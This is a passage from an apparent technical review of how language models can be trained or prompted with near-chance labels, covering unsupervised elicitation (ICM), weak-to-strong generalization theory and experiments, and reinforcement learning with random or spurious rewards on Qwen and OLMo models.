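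Near-chance labels would be some help in detecting a collapse. Given 2,560 labels that are 55% accurate, a labelling that is 75% accurate should agree with about 1,344 of them, and one that is 46% accurate with about 1,270. Chance moves each count by about 25, so the difference is large enough to give a fairly reliable warning. With only 256 such labels, the expected difference is about 7 and chance moves each count by 8, so the check would be useless.

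Other attempts have gone better. One member of the original team replicated the findings on a different model with separate code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models. On about 2,000 everyday judgements, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. On a benchmark divided by ethical theory, Llama 3.1 8B went from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels did about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, or better. However, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as starting from chat models and the ICM version from base models.

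ICM is slow in any case. Each step of the search recomputes the probability of every label so far, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, and typically more because ICM needs two to four steps per label. On four H200 chips, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples using ICM with the 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

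A further weakness of the TruthfulQA result is that its consistency rule depended on the golden labels, as Shrivastava and colleagues found. Each question comes with several candidate answers, and the rule required two answers to share a label exactly when their golden labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and lists conflicting answers that are all wrong. The model must label them all True or all False, so recognising one obvious error is enough to label the rest correctly.

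For a question with six answers, this rule leaves only 2 of 64 possible labellings, so it supplies five of the six bits of label information. That information can't account for the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues dropped the rule, but the 90.9% probably overstates what the model could do unaided. GSM8K doesn't have this problem, because anyone can see from the solutions whether two final answers differ.

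### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

Why should labels that fit together also be true? Qiu and colleagues offer a theory built on a close relative of mutual predictability. Their *coherence* predicts each label from the earlier ones only:

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, labels 1 to n − 1).

If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, this sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels, and −χ is the number of bits needed to transmit them. The most coherent labelling is therefore the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model.

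A labelling of solutions can be the most coherent overall even if the model would often prefer a different label when judging one solution at a time. In Qiu and colleagues' example, someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3, and the other 0.7 is spread evenly over four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, even though mayonnaise is the least likely choice for each food. Picking the most likely choice for each food separately would therefore miss the most likely pair.

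The theory covers several methods of searching for coherence. Debate, where two copies of a model revise opposing arguments in response to each other, is an exact case of this search. Bootstrapping approximates it, and ICM optimises a two-way version in which each label depends on later labels as well as earlier ones. The theory assumes, as mentioned earlier, that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Nobody has a bound on the error when prompting or fine-tuning breaks this assumption.

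Qiu and colleagues then apply the cautious learning rule from earlier, with description length as the penalty, to N correct labels. If the true labelling has coherence χ*, they prove that the result's accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ* + log₂ e.

With 2,560 golden labels, δ = 5% and a true labelling that takes 10 bits to describe, the guaranteed accuracy is 86%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the description gets longer. A model that assigned about 93% probability to each of 2,560 correct labels would still need about 256 bits to describe them, and the guarantee would drop to 36%, which is worse than guessing.

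In their central theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very small δ, the prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the best value of a certain lower bound on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior anyone can get, because it has learned from the largest sample. They note that a method with the best guaranteed minimum may still do worse than others on ordinary tasks, and that they haven't compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment.

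Neither result covers learning with no labels, because the guarantees become empty as N approaches zero. Applying them to ICM requires counting the pretraining text as the labelled data, which is still a conjecture. The conjecture is that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the penalised learning above, provided the number of unlabelled examples is chosen to suit the amount of relevant pretraining data. Qiu and colleagues support it with a heuristic argument and say that nothing else in the paper depends on it.

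In their small experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly resampled its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%. That round came about halfway through, so the search kept following coherence after accuracy had begun to fall. Here too, choosing the best round requires the correct answers.

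### Where the missing labels' information comes from

Methods that use no labels still receive information about the task, mostly from pretraining. Some of that information may be golden labels, since Llama's training text isn't public and nobody can rule out that it included GSM8K or TruthfulQA answers. Wen and colleagues point out that the base models scored near chance zero-shot. This is weak evidence against leaked labels, because a model can score near chance even when it has learned the concept. Their better argument is that the data for the Claude assistant can't have been in the pretraining text.

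The prompt's wording specifies what the model should judge, and the label words fix the polarity. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the ICM work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that people must still supply a task description or a list of principles, because the method gives limited control over what the model does.

For two solutions with different answers, the consistency rule excludes one of the four possible pairs of labels, which provides about 0.42 bits. If the 2,560 arithmetic solutions formed 1,280 such pairs, the rule would supply about 530 bits, nearly thirty times as many as 2,560 near-chance labels would. It would eliminate a concept such as "mentions money", which would often apply to both solutions in a pair. But it would not eliminate "the longest solution to each problem", which never breaks the rule, so the rule narrows down the possible labels much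 more than the possible concepts.

Balanced data also helps. Burns and colleagues raised their zero-shot average from 62.8% to 67.2% by shifting the cut-off until half the answers were positive, which requires knowing that the classes are equal. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No method that relied on those sets ranked a malicious sequence below a safe one more than about 75% of the time. Balance isn't always essential, though. On GSM8K, CCS did as well as usual, or better, when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

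Canavan and colleagues list two other favourable conditions in the usual benchmarks: every item has a definite answer, and no other feature is more salient than the truth. A user with unlabelled data and a near-chance supervisor can't easily check the second condition.

Golden labels can also influence the experimenters' choices. Wen and colleagues reported CCS results for the best layer and the better polarity. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so they chose one of 64 combinations, which can use up to 6 bits of information from the golden labels. A supervisor who is right 55% of the time would need to give at least 830 labels to supply that much. The adjustments to α are less of a concern because Wen and colleagues based them on the speed of the search, not on accuracy.

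On the arithmetic task, none of this distinguishes "correct throughout" from "arrives at the right number". Neither concept marks two different answers to the same problem as True, and either labelling could be highly coherent to a model that has learned both concepts.

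## How much does a strong model gain from a supervisor who is barely better than chance?

A supervisor's labels could teach a model to distinguish solutions that are correct throughout from those that only reach the right number, which the model may have no reason to do on its own. But the model has to learn the concept behind the labels without learning the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Most of the evidence for it comes from supervisors whose accuracy is well above chance.

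### The 2023 experiments

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The experiment replaced the human supervisor with a small model and had three training steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on golden labels and let it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
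3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on golden labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the student's share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

On the arithmetic task, the ceiling is about 78%. If a supervisor with 55% accuracy trained a student to 70%, the PGR would be 15/23, or 0.65. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

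The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences between chatbot answers. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was much poorer on the preference task. Few-shot prompting with weak labels gave a similar overall pattern and became competitive with fine-tuning for the largest models.

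These supervisors had trained on golden labels for the task, so even the GPT-2-level ones had an advantage over a person who is nearly guessing. They also gave *soft labels*, which are probabilities rather than plain verdicts and can carry far more information. For example, a supervisor who is certain and right about a tenth of the solutions, and guesses at random on the rest, produces labels that are 55% accurate. If the supervisor also marks which labels are certain, each label supplies 0.1 bits on average, about 14 times as much as an unmarked label of the same accuracy. Asking a near-chance annotator how sure they are might therefore help more than asking for more labels, provided the annotator can tell when they are right.

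PGR is also misleading when the supervisor is close to chance. Llama 3.1 8B reached about 61% on the arithmetic task with four randomly labelled examples. Measured against a 55% accurate supervisor, that is a PGR of 0.26, although the supervisor contributed nothing. PGR is also higher when the supervisor is worse, even if the student's accuracy is the same. A student at 70% has a PGR of 0.38 against a 65% accurate supervisor and 0.65 against a 55% accurate one.

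Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues object to the 2023 comparison for a related reason in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024). They argue that weak supervision has worked only if the student beats the same strong model without that supervision. This is clearly the right test for near-chance labels, because almost any competent model will beat the supervisor.

### Forty-eight labels from people who were nearly guessing

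The closest direct test with near-chance human labels is the author-gender task of Wen and colleagues, in which the model judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The model's prompt contained the 48 training pairs with the five annotators' labels, which were 53.8% accurate. The labels were perfectly consistent, so checking them against the rule that both posts in a pair can't be the man's would not have exposed any errors.

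The model reached 80.5% with golden labels, 79.7% with ICM's labels, and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o. Prompting with the human labels and using commercial chat models with no examples both did worse than golden labels and ICM.

One would expect the human labels to fail here. At 53.8% accuracy, each label supplies about 0.004 bits, so all 48 supply about 0.2 bits. That isn't enough to settle even the polarity, which would take about 470 labels of this quality for 95% reliability. 53.8% of 48 isn't a whole number, but it matches 129 right answers out of 240, so the figure may be an average over five people who each labelled every pair. Even 240 separate judgements of that quality would supply slightly less than one bit.

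Labels also had little room to improve accuracy on this task. Wen and colleagues reported a zero-shot accuracy of about 65%, 15 points below the accuracy with golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the measurement and found a gap of only about 3 points, with zero-shot accuracy at about 75%. They don't know why the figures differ but suspect the prompt format. Their figures and the annotators' 60% accuracy on the test pairs give the model a PGR of 15/18, or 0.83, before it receives any labels.

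Random labels lower accuracy on this task, so the human labels may have lowered it too. But the result is almost no evidence about fine-tuning on several thousand such labels. Based on the bit counts, that is where they could start to help.

### A theory in which labels pick a concept

Somerstep and colleagues treat weak-to-strong training as the selection of a latent concept. In their model, the strong model has K concepts and answers according to one of them at random, with weights α₁ to α_K:

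P(y | x) = Σₖ αₖ φ(y; βₖ·x, σ²).

Here x is the question in numerical form, y is the answer, and φ is a bell curve centred on βₖ·x with variance σ², where the vector βₖ defines concept k. The supervisor uses the intended concept, k*, but applies it badly. A *noisy* supervisor adds random errors to its answers, while a *biased* one makes systematic errors because it uses a slightly wrong vector, βʷ.

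Ordinary fine-tuning fits the supervisor's answers with some penalty, η, for moving away from the original model. For a biased supervisor, Somerstep and colleagues prove that the student's expected squared error is at least

[1/(1+η)]² ε_w² + [η/(1+η)]² ε_s² + [η/(1+η)²] (1 − α_k*)(1 − β_k*·βʷ),

where ε_w² is the supervisor's squared bias and ε_s² is the original model's. With no penalty, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. With a very large penalty, it hardly moves and keeps its own bias, which comes from mixing the intended concept with others. At η = 1, a quarter of each remains, plus the last term. The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, so collecting more of them can't remove this error.

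With the noisy supervisor, however, fine-tuning without a penalty gives the right result on average, though it needs more data than it would with golden answers. The negative result therefore applies to systematic errors, and it leaves open how well fine-tuning works when a near-chance supervisor makes random mistakes.

Somerstep and colleagues propose a *refinement* step to avoid copying the bias:

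1. Put some of the supervisor's labelled examples in a prompt.
2. Ask the original strong model, with its weights unchanged, to answer the remaining training questions.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on these new answers and discard the supervisor's.

The examples only have to show which concept the supervisor had in mind. The answers come from the strong model, which can apply that concept properly. If the model weighs the examples as a Bayesian would, the student's error is at most a constant times

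dσ²/m + Σ_{k≠k*} (αₖ/α_k*) e^(−ρn),

where d is the number of input dimensions, m is the number of refined answers and n is the number of examples in the prompt. The ratio αₖ/α_k* is how strongly the prior favours the wrong concept k, and ρ is the evidence that each example supplies against it. For a biased supervisor, ρ = (β_k*·βʷ)²/(36σ²).

As with the earlier count of labels, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the supervisor's quality. With σ² = 1, offsetting a prior of 1,000 to 1 against the intended concept takes about 1,000 examples if the overlap β_k*·βʷ is 0.5, and about 25,000 if it is 0.1.

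The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the concepts are all perpendicular to one another and that the supervisor's wrong vector overlaps with no concept except the intended one. This means the supervisor can be weak, but its mistakes never favor another concept. A supervisor who prefers long solutions would break this assumption if the model has a concept of length.

The experiments show separately how well a student learns its supervisor's style and how much it copies its supervisor's errors. Four small models answered questions in the voice of a pirate, often wrongly. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B named John Wayne. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given other pirate answers as examples, kept the accent and correctly named Paul Newman. A GPT-4o judge scored fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini out of 10 for content and for style. With Llama 2's answers as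 the weak labels, refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style on TruthfulQA questions. Training an intermediate model first and letting it supervise the larger one scored 3.8 and 8.4, so the student learned the voice along with the errors. A stand-in for the confidence term scored 7.9 and 2.4, so the student stayed accurate but mostly failed to learn the voice.

On two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on weak solutions often made it substantially worse, regardless of which of three supervisors wrote them. Refined solutions improved it, but GPT-4o mini gained little even from those.

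One or two written answers are enough to show that a supervisor wants a pirate's voice, because a written answer can carry many bits of information. But specifying a single prompt might take well over a thousand True or False labels if they are only 55% accurate. Refinement suits supervisors who show clearly what they want but do the task badly, and an annotator whose labels are barely better than chance doesn't show that clearly.

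*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) extends this theory and finds that refinement is biased too. In its setting, the intended behaviour can be a blend of several concepts. The proposed remedy estimates the concepts and their proportions in both the strong model's answers and the supervisor's, then matches the concepts across the two. The final predictor takes the proportions from the supervisor and the concepts from the strong model. This uses each for what it does well, but it requires a statistical model of the concepts, which nobody has for a real language model.

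### When the student needs its pretraining

In these theories the strong model has the concept from the start. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the case where it doesn't, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the right answer to an input x depends on a single direction v* in d-dimensional space, through a curved function f(v*·x). The supervisor applies the same function to a somewhat wrong direction. Training has to turn the strong model's direction, w, towards v*.

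The function f is "hard" in the sense that it has no linear or quadratic trend to guide an untrained student toward v*. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to v*. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that a student starting from such a direction learns essentially nothing, even from golden labels, if the number of labels grows only in proportion to d.

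Pretraining enters as the search for the direction in which unlabelled data varies most. If that direction is close enough to v*, the student starts inside a region where training pulls it the right way in spite of the supervisor's errors. Its expected squared distance from v* after T steps is then at most

c(2 − 2τ) + (1 − c)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where c = (1 − δμ/d)^T,

plus an amount that vanishes as d grows. The boundary of the good region lies where w·v* equals τ, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards v*. The step size is δ/d, G bounds the noise in each step, and φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can push the average step off course. As training goes on, c shrinks and the bound moves from its starting value, 2 − 2τ, towards a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias.

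The direction found in the unlabelled data has no sign, because v and −v explain the variation equally well. Yao and colleagues choose the one that fits the weak labels better. As in the case where only the polarity is missing, the weak supervisor adds one bit to a concept the model learned in pretraining, before any fine-tuning begins.

The theorem doesn't cover the whole near-chance case. It assumes that φ is small compared with μ, which probably isn't true when the supervisor's direction is only slightly better than random. The supervisor's errors are also systematic, because it always gives the same wrong answer to the same input. For three common functions, the guarantee holds only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v*, although in simulations it could start up to about 50 degrees away.

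Yao and colleagues took 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B. They trained each checkpoint on labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor of the same family, using data about which chatbot answers are helpful or harmless. Early checkpoints, such as the first 15 for Pythia, performed worse than their supervisor after this training. Later checkpoints outperformed it, and their performance then levelled off. Performance correlated with how well a linear probe could already predict the golden labels from the model's activations, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness.

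The experiment's design makes that outcome less surprising. The students' weights were frozen, and training only fitted a linear layer on top of them. A student trained this way can't build a missing representation however good its labels are, so the representation has to come from pretraining. The experiment does show when useful representations appear, and that training on weak labels can then make use of them. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge theoretical work in which students without pretraining overtake their supervisors in other settings, so their claim that pretraining is "necessary" applies to hard concepts of the kind they assume.

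### Many poor labels or a few good ones

A supervisor with a fixed budget can often choose between more labels and better ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. The weak labels came from a fine-tuned Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on the weak labels first, then on the good ones. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three question-answering datasets.

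| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Buying only weak labels worked best at small budgets, only good labels at large ones, and a mixture in between. About half of the $257 budget went to roughly 1,200 weak labels and the rest to about 135 good ones. At this budget, giving good labels to the solutions the model was least confident on after the weak-label stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though the difference is within the margin of error.

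Adding two weakly labelled examples to every prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 5 points at the $65 budget. Label quality mattered much more in the fine-tuning data than in the prompt, where it made little difference. This fits the earlier evidence that examples in a prompt mostly help a model recognise the task. Few-shot prompting alone stayed at 58% at every budget. The extra confidence term, which had helped GPT-4 a lot in 2023, didn't help here, and Mallen and Belrose note that it hadn't helped smaller models in the original experiments either.

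Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 256 or 1,024 good labels brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew, but even that many didn't reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about the smallest training set OpenAI's service accepted, although its earlier post-training may have made its knowledge especially easy to elicit on this exam. The weak labels in that experiment were 70.2% accurate.

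The advice to buy weak labels on a small budget probably doesn't extend to near-chance labels. If errors are random, a label with 70.2% accuracy supplies about 0.12 bits, so ten of them carry slightly more information than one golden label, which supplies 1 bit. Ten labels with 55% accuracy carry only 0.07 bits in total. If a golden label costs as much as ten weak ones, weak labels give more bits per dollar only when they are more than about 68% accurate. For 55% accurate labels to give more bits per dollar, each would have to cost less than 1/138 as much as a golden label.

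This comparison leaves out a practical advantage of having more labels. Fine-tuning on a dozen examples often fails for reasons unrelated to how much information the labels carry, such as having too few steps to fit a new output layer. Labels from a near-chance annotator could help with that, but so could random labels or the model's own predictions.

### Does a more accurate supervisor make a better teacher?

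With several weak supervisors available, it seems natural to pick the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can be the wrong choice, because a student doesn't absorb all errors equally. In their main case the student is linear: it can represent some patterns and simply can't produce others. Errors that follow a pattern it can't represent drop out in training, and it inherits the rest in full. For a single supervisor,

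student's error = A + (the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent),

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels.

Suppose A is 2 and a supervisor's squared error of 5 has two parts, of sizes 1 and 4. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the small part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the large one. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, in which equally accurate supervisors produce students with these two errors. In a simulated set of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no preferred direction, but only 0.34 when the errors were structured.

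A stronger student may not always filter out more of its supervisor's mistakes, because it can represent more patterns, including the ones in those mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as one way their experiments may be too easy. Future models will probably clearly represent how humans judge things, mistakes included, whereas GPT-4 may not have clearly represented how a GPT-2-level model errs.

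*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests whether the similarity between a supervisor and a student before training predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of real models and 15 of the 2023 tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. For example, if a student with 60% accuracy learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%, each may have known things that the other didn't. That explanation works much less well for a supervisor at 55%, which has little knowledge to pass on, so nearly all of the student's gain would have to come from what it already knew.

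Unlabelled data alone isn't enough to identify the best supervisor for a given student. Li and Cai construct two worlds that are indistinguishable without golden labels but require opposite choices of supervisor. A small number of golden labels can be enough, because they are needed only to compare supervisors, not to learn the concept. Comparing five supervisors requires estimating at most four unknown quantities, however large the student is. These results hold for linear students with squared error and in synthetic experiments, and Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy is as misleading in practice.

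### The missing measurements

Few experiments vary the supervisor's edge over chance near zero while holding the strength of the student's prior fixed, so the size of the gain from a near-chance supervisor remains mostly a prediction. Burns and colleagues varied the size of the supervisor model, which changes both how many mistakes it makes and which ones. Yao and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and varied how much pretraining the student had. The human labels in the author-gender task give one accuracy at one sample size, on a task where the model hardly needed help. By Bayes' rule, a model with a reasonable prior on the intended concept should find it from a few thousand labels with random errors and an edge of 0.05, but none of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning does.

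## Why can random rewards improve a model's reasoning?

Reinforcement learning experiments have come closer to testing this than weak-to-strong training has, because researchers have trained models on rewards of widely varying accuracy, including random ones. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each answer the model writes, usually by comparing its final number with an answer key. Some models improved a great deal even when the reward did not depend on the answer.

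### From a group of answers to an update

GRPO, the method in most of these experiments, repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to one problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each reward becomes an *advantage*, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1.
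4. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the answers have no effect.

Random rewards replace the checker with a coin toss for each answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that these rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, because each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size. It also proves that changing the answer key wouldn't change the distribution of trained models, since nothing in training depends on the key. As with random labels in a prompt, any improvement must come from the model, the text of the problems or the update rule.

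Updates that average to zero can still change accuracy on average. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a step in one direction lowers this to 15% while the opposite step raises it to 45%. If both steps are equally likely, the average accuracy after one step is 30%. If the steps instead led to 0% and 25%, the average would fall to 12.5%. Mao and colleagues show that whether average accuracy rises or falls depends on how performance curves around the starting point, so a gain isn't guaranteed.

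### Large gains on one family of models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
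| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But Shao and colleagues found that rewards like these often failed to help other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and they warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

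Training most visibly changed the model's style, by making an existing habit more consistent. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are more often right when it includes code. The share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under meaningless rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors.

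Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should be credited with better reasoning only if the trained model beats the original model with a few-shot prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If the wrong prompt can lower a model's score that much, training can raise it again without improving the model's mathematics.

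### Does clipping favour what the model already does?

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far training moves a token's probability. GRPO may use the same batch of answers for several updates, and it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops pushing a token's probability further from its original value once it has changed by more than 20%.

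The table shows the push on a token whose answer has an equal chance of an advantage of 1 or −1.

| Change in the token's probability | Push if the advantage is 1 | Push if it is −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by more than 20% | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| Within 20% | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Down by more than 20% | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Clipping tends to push a token's probability back toward its earlier value once it leaves a certain range. For a token that started at 0.5, that range is 0.4 to 0.6. For a token that started at 0.85, it is 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping can only push this second token's probability up. Random rewards can therefore make very likely tokens even more likely, without doing the same for unlikely ones.

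The argument is sound, but the effect may be too small to matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive limits on its size and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. They find that clipping lowers the entropy of the model's answers, making them more predictable, but that this alone doesn't guarantee better answers. For example, a model that is usually wrong can give the same wrong answers more often.

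Clipping also can't be necessary for a gain. In 55 training runs on OLMo 2, Mao and colleagues recorded no token outside the 20% clipping range, yet accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 16.0% to 85.5% in one run with random rewards. They note that Shao and colleagues also saw occasional successes with clipping switched off. Clipping may still have made the gains on Qwen more consistent.

### Memorised test problems

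Qwen's pretraining data may have included MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of reward errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), describes a test in which models had to complete the text of a problem given its beginning. Qwen reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards still produced steady gains, but random rewards didn't. The paper explains this by combining memorisation with clipping. When a model has memorised an answer, it gives each token a probability close to 1, so clipping can only push those probabilities up. On a new ten-step calculation the probabilities are lower, and random updates mostly keep them inside the range where the average push is zero.

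In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the memorised answers inside the model. Mao and colleagues report that Yan and Li's team gave the model partial prompts, swapped activations between runs and altered individual neurons. The team argues that middle layers retrieve the memorised answer and later layers adapt to it. They also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, a different test, which they tentatively attribute to better formatting or to ability the model hadn't been using.

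Contamination is the best explanation for much of the MATH-500 gain, but it can't explain every gain from random rewards. Chen and colleagues report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math. They suggest that stronger models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. This explains why random rewards would harm a strong model less, but not why they would improve it. Their experiments also rely mainly on MATH-500, and they cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

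### Training one model from 37 starting points

Mao and colleagues avoided the public test by generating 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing. They took 37 saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of OLMo 2 7B: 25 from its main pretraining, mostly on web text, and 12 from *mid-training*, a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality data. They trained each checkpoint for 500 updates, four times with correct rewards and eight times with rewards decided by coin toss. They distinguish three stages based on which rewards help.

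| Stage | Example checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens, the end of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

A model's accuracy before training with rewards doesn't show at what point in pretraining it becomes able to learn from them. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%, respectively. This point also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards already raised accuracy to 97.5% on questions about invented people and cities, which the model could answer by combining facts in the prompt.

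The second change came when mid-training began. The new data included GSM8K's training set and other problems in the same style. The model hadn't seen the test problems, so it couldn't recall their answers, but it had just seen many similar ones. This fits a weaker version of the contamination explanation, in which the model has practised a method rather than memorised answers.

Random rewards mostly made accuracy more varied, with some very good results, but they did not improve it reliably. Of the eight runs with coin-toss rewards at the example checkpoint, four reached 59% or more and the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across all 96 coin-toss runs in mid-training, average accuracy rose only from 18.5% to about 22%. Fifteen of those runs ended at 50% or higher, whereas none of the 200 from the main pretraining did.

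Finding the good runs requires information about correctness. Mao and colleagues show that choosing the best of eight runs can supply up to 3 bits of information. A near-chance supervisor could help make that choice. If it judges answers with 55% accuracy and its errors are random, it needs to judge about 360 answers from each run to distinguish a run with 77% accuracy from one with 16% at 95% confidence.

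The scoring makes the gains harder to interpret. All fifteen high-scoring runs fell below 50% when a correct answer also had to appear on its own line in the requested format, and eleven fell to zero. Some models answered the question and then invented another, so the scorer could take its number from the invented question. In a related experiment, ignoring the invented questions raised the starting score at the end of pretraining from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the score for the checkpoint 5 billion tokens later rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. The "receptive" model could therefore already solve many more problems than its original score reflected, and correct rewards may have partly taught it when to stop writing.

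That experiment also tested whether stronger models gain only because they write better answers. Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin tosses, without clipping. When trained on answers the earlier checkpoint had written, the later one reached as high as 80%, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%, so the difference must come from the model being trained. But only one of six comparisons planned in advance remained statistically significant after correction. It showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down, when trained on those answers. The evidence that it improved more is weaker.

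Random rewards can raise a model's accuracy even when the training prompts contain no real problems. Mao and colleagues took the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, and replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, although the average fell to 17.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A prompt that only names the task is apparently enough to bring out the model's mathematical habits, which random updates can then strengthen or damage.

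A short period of correct rewards made success more likely, but the coin-toss rewards that followed didn't reliably preserve the gains. After 50 updates with correct rewards and 450 with coin-toss rewards, three of five runs ended more than 10 points above where they started. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by update 100, then fell to 1% and 3%.

### One training problem, or eight

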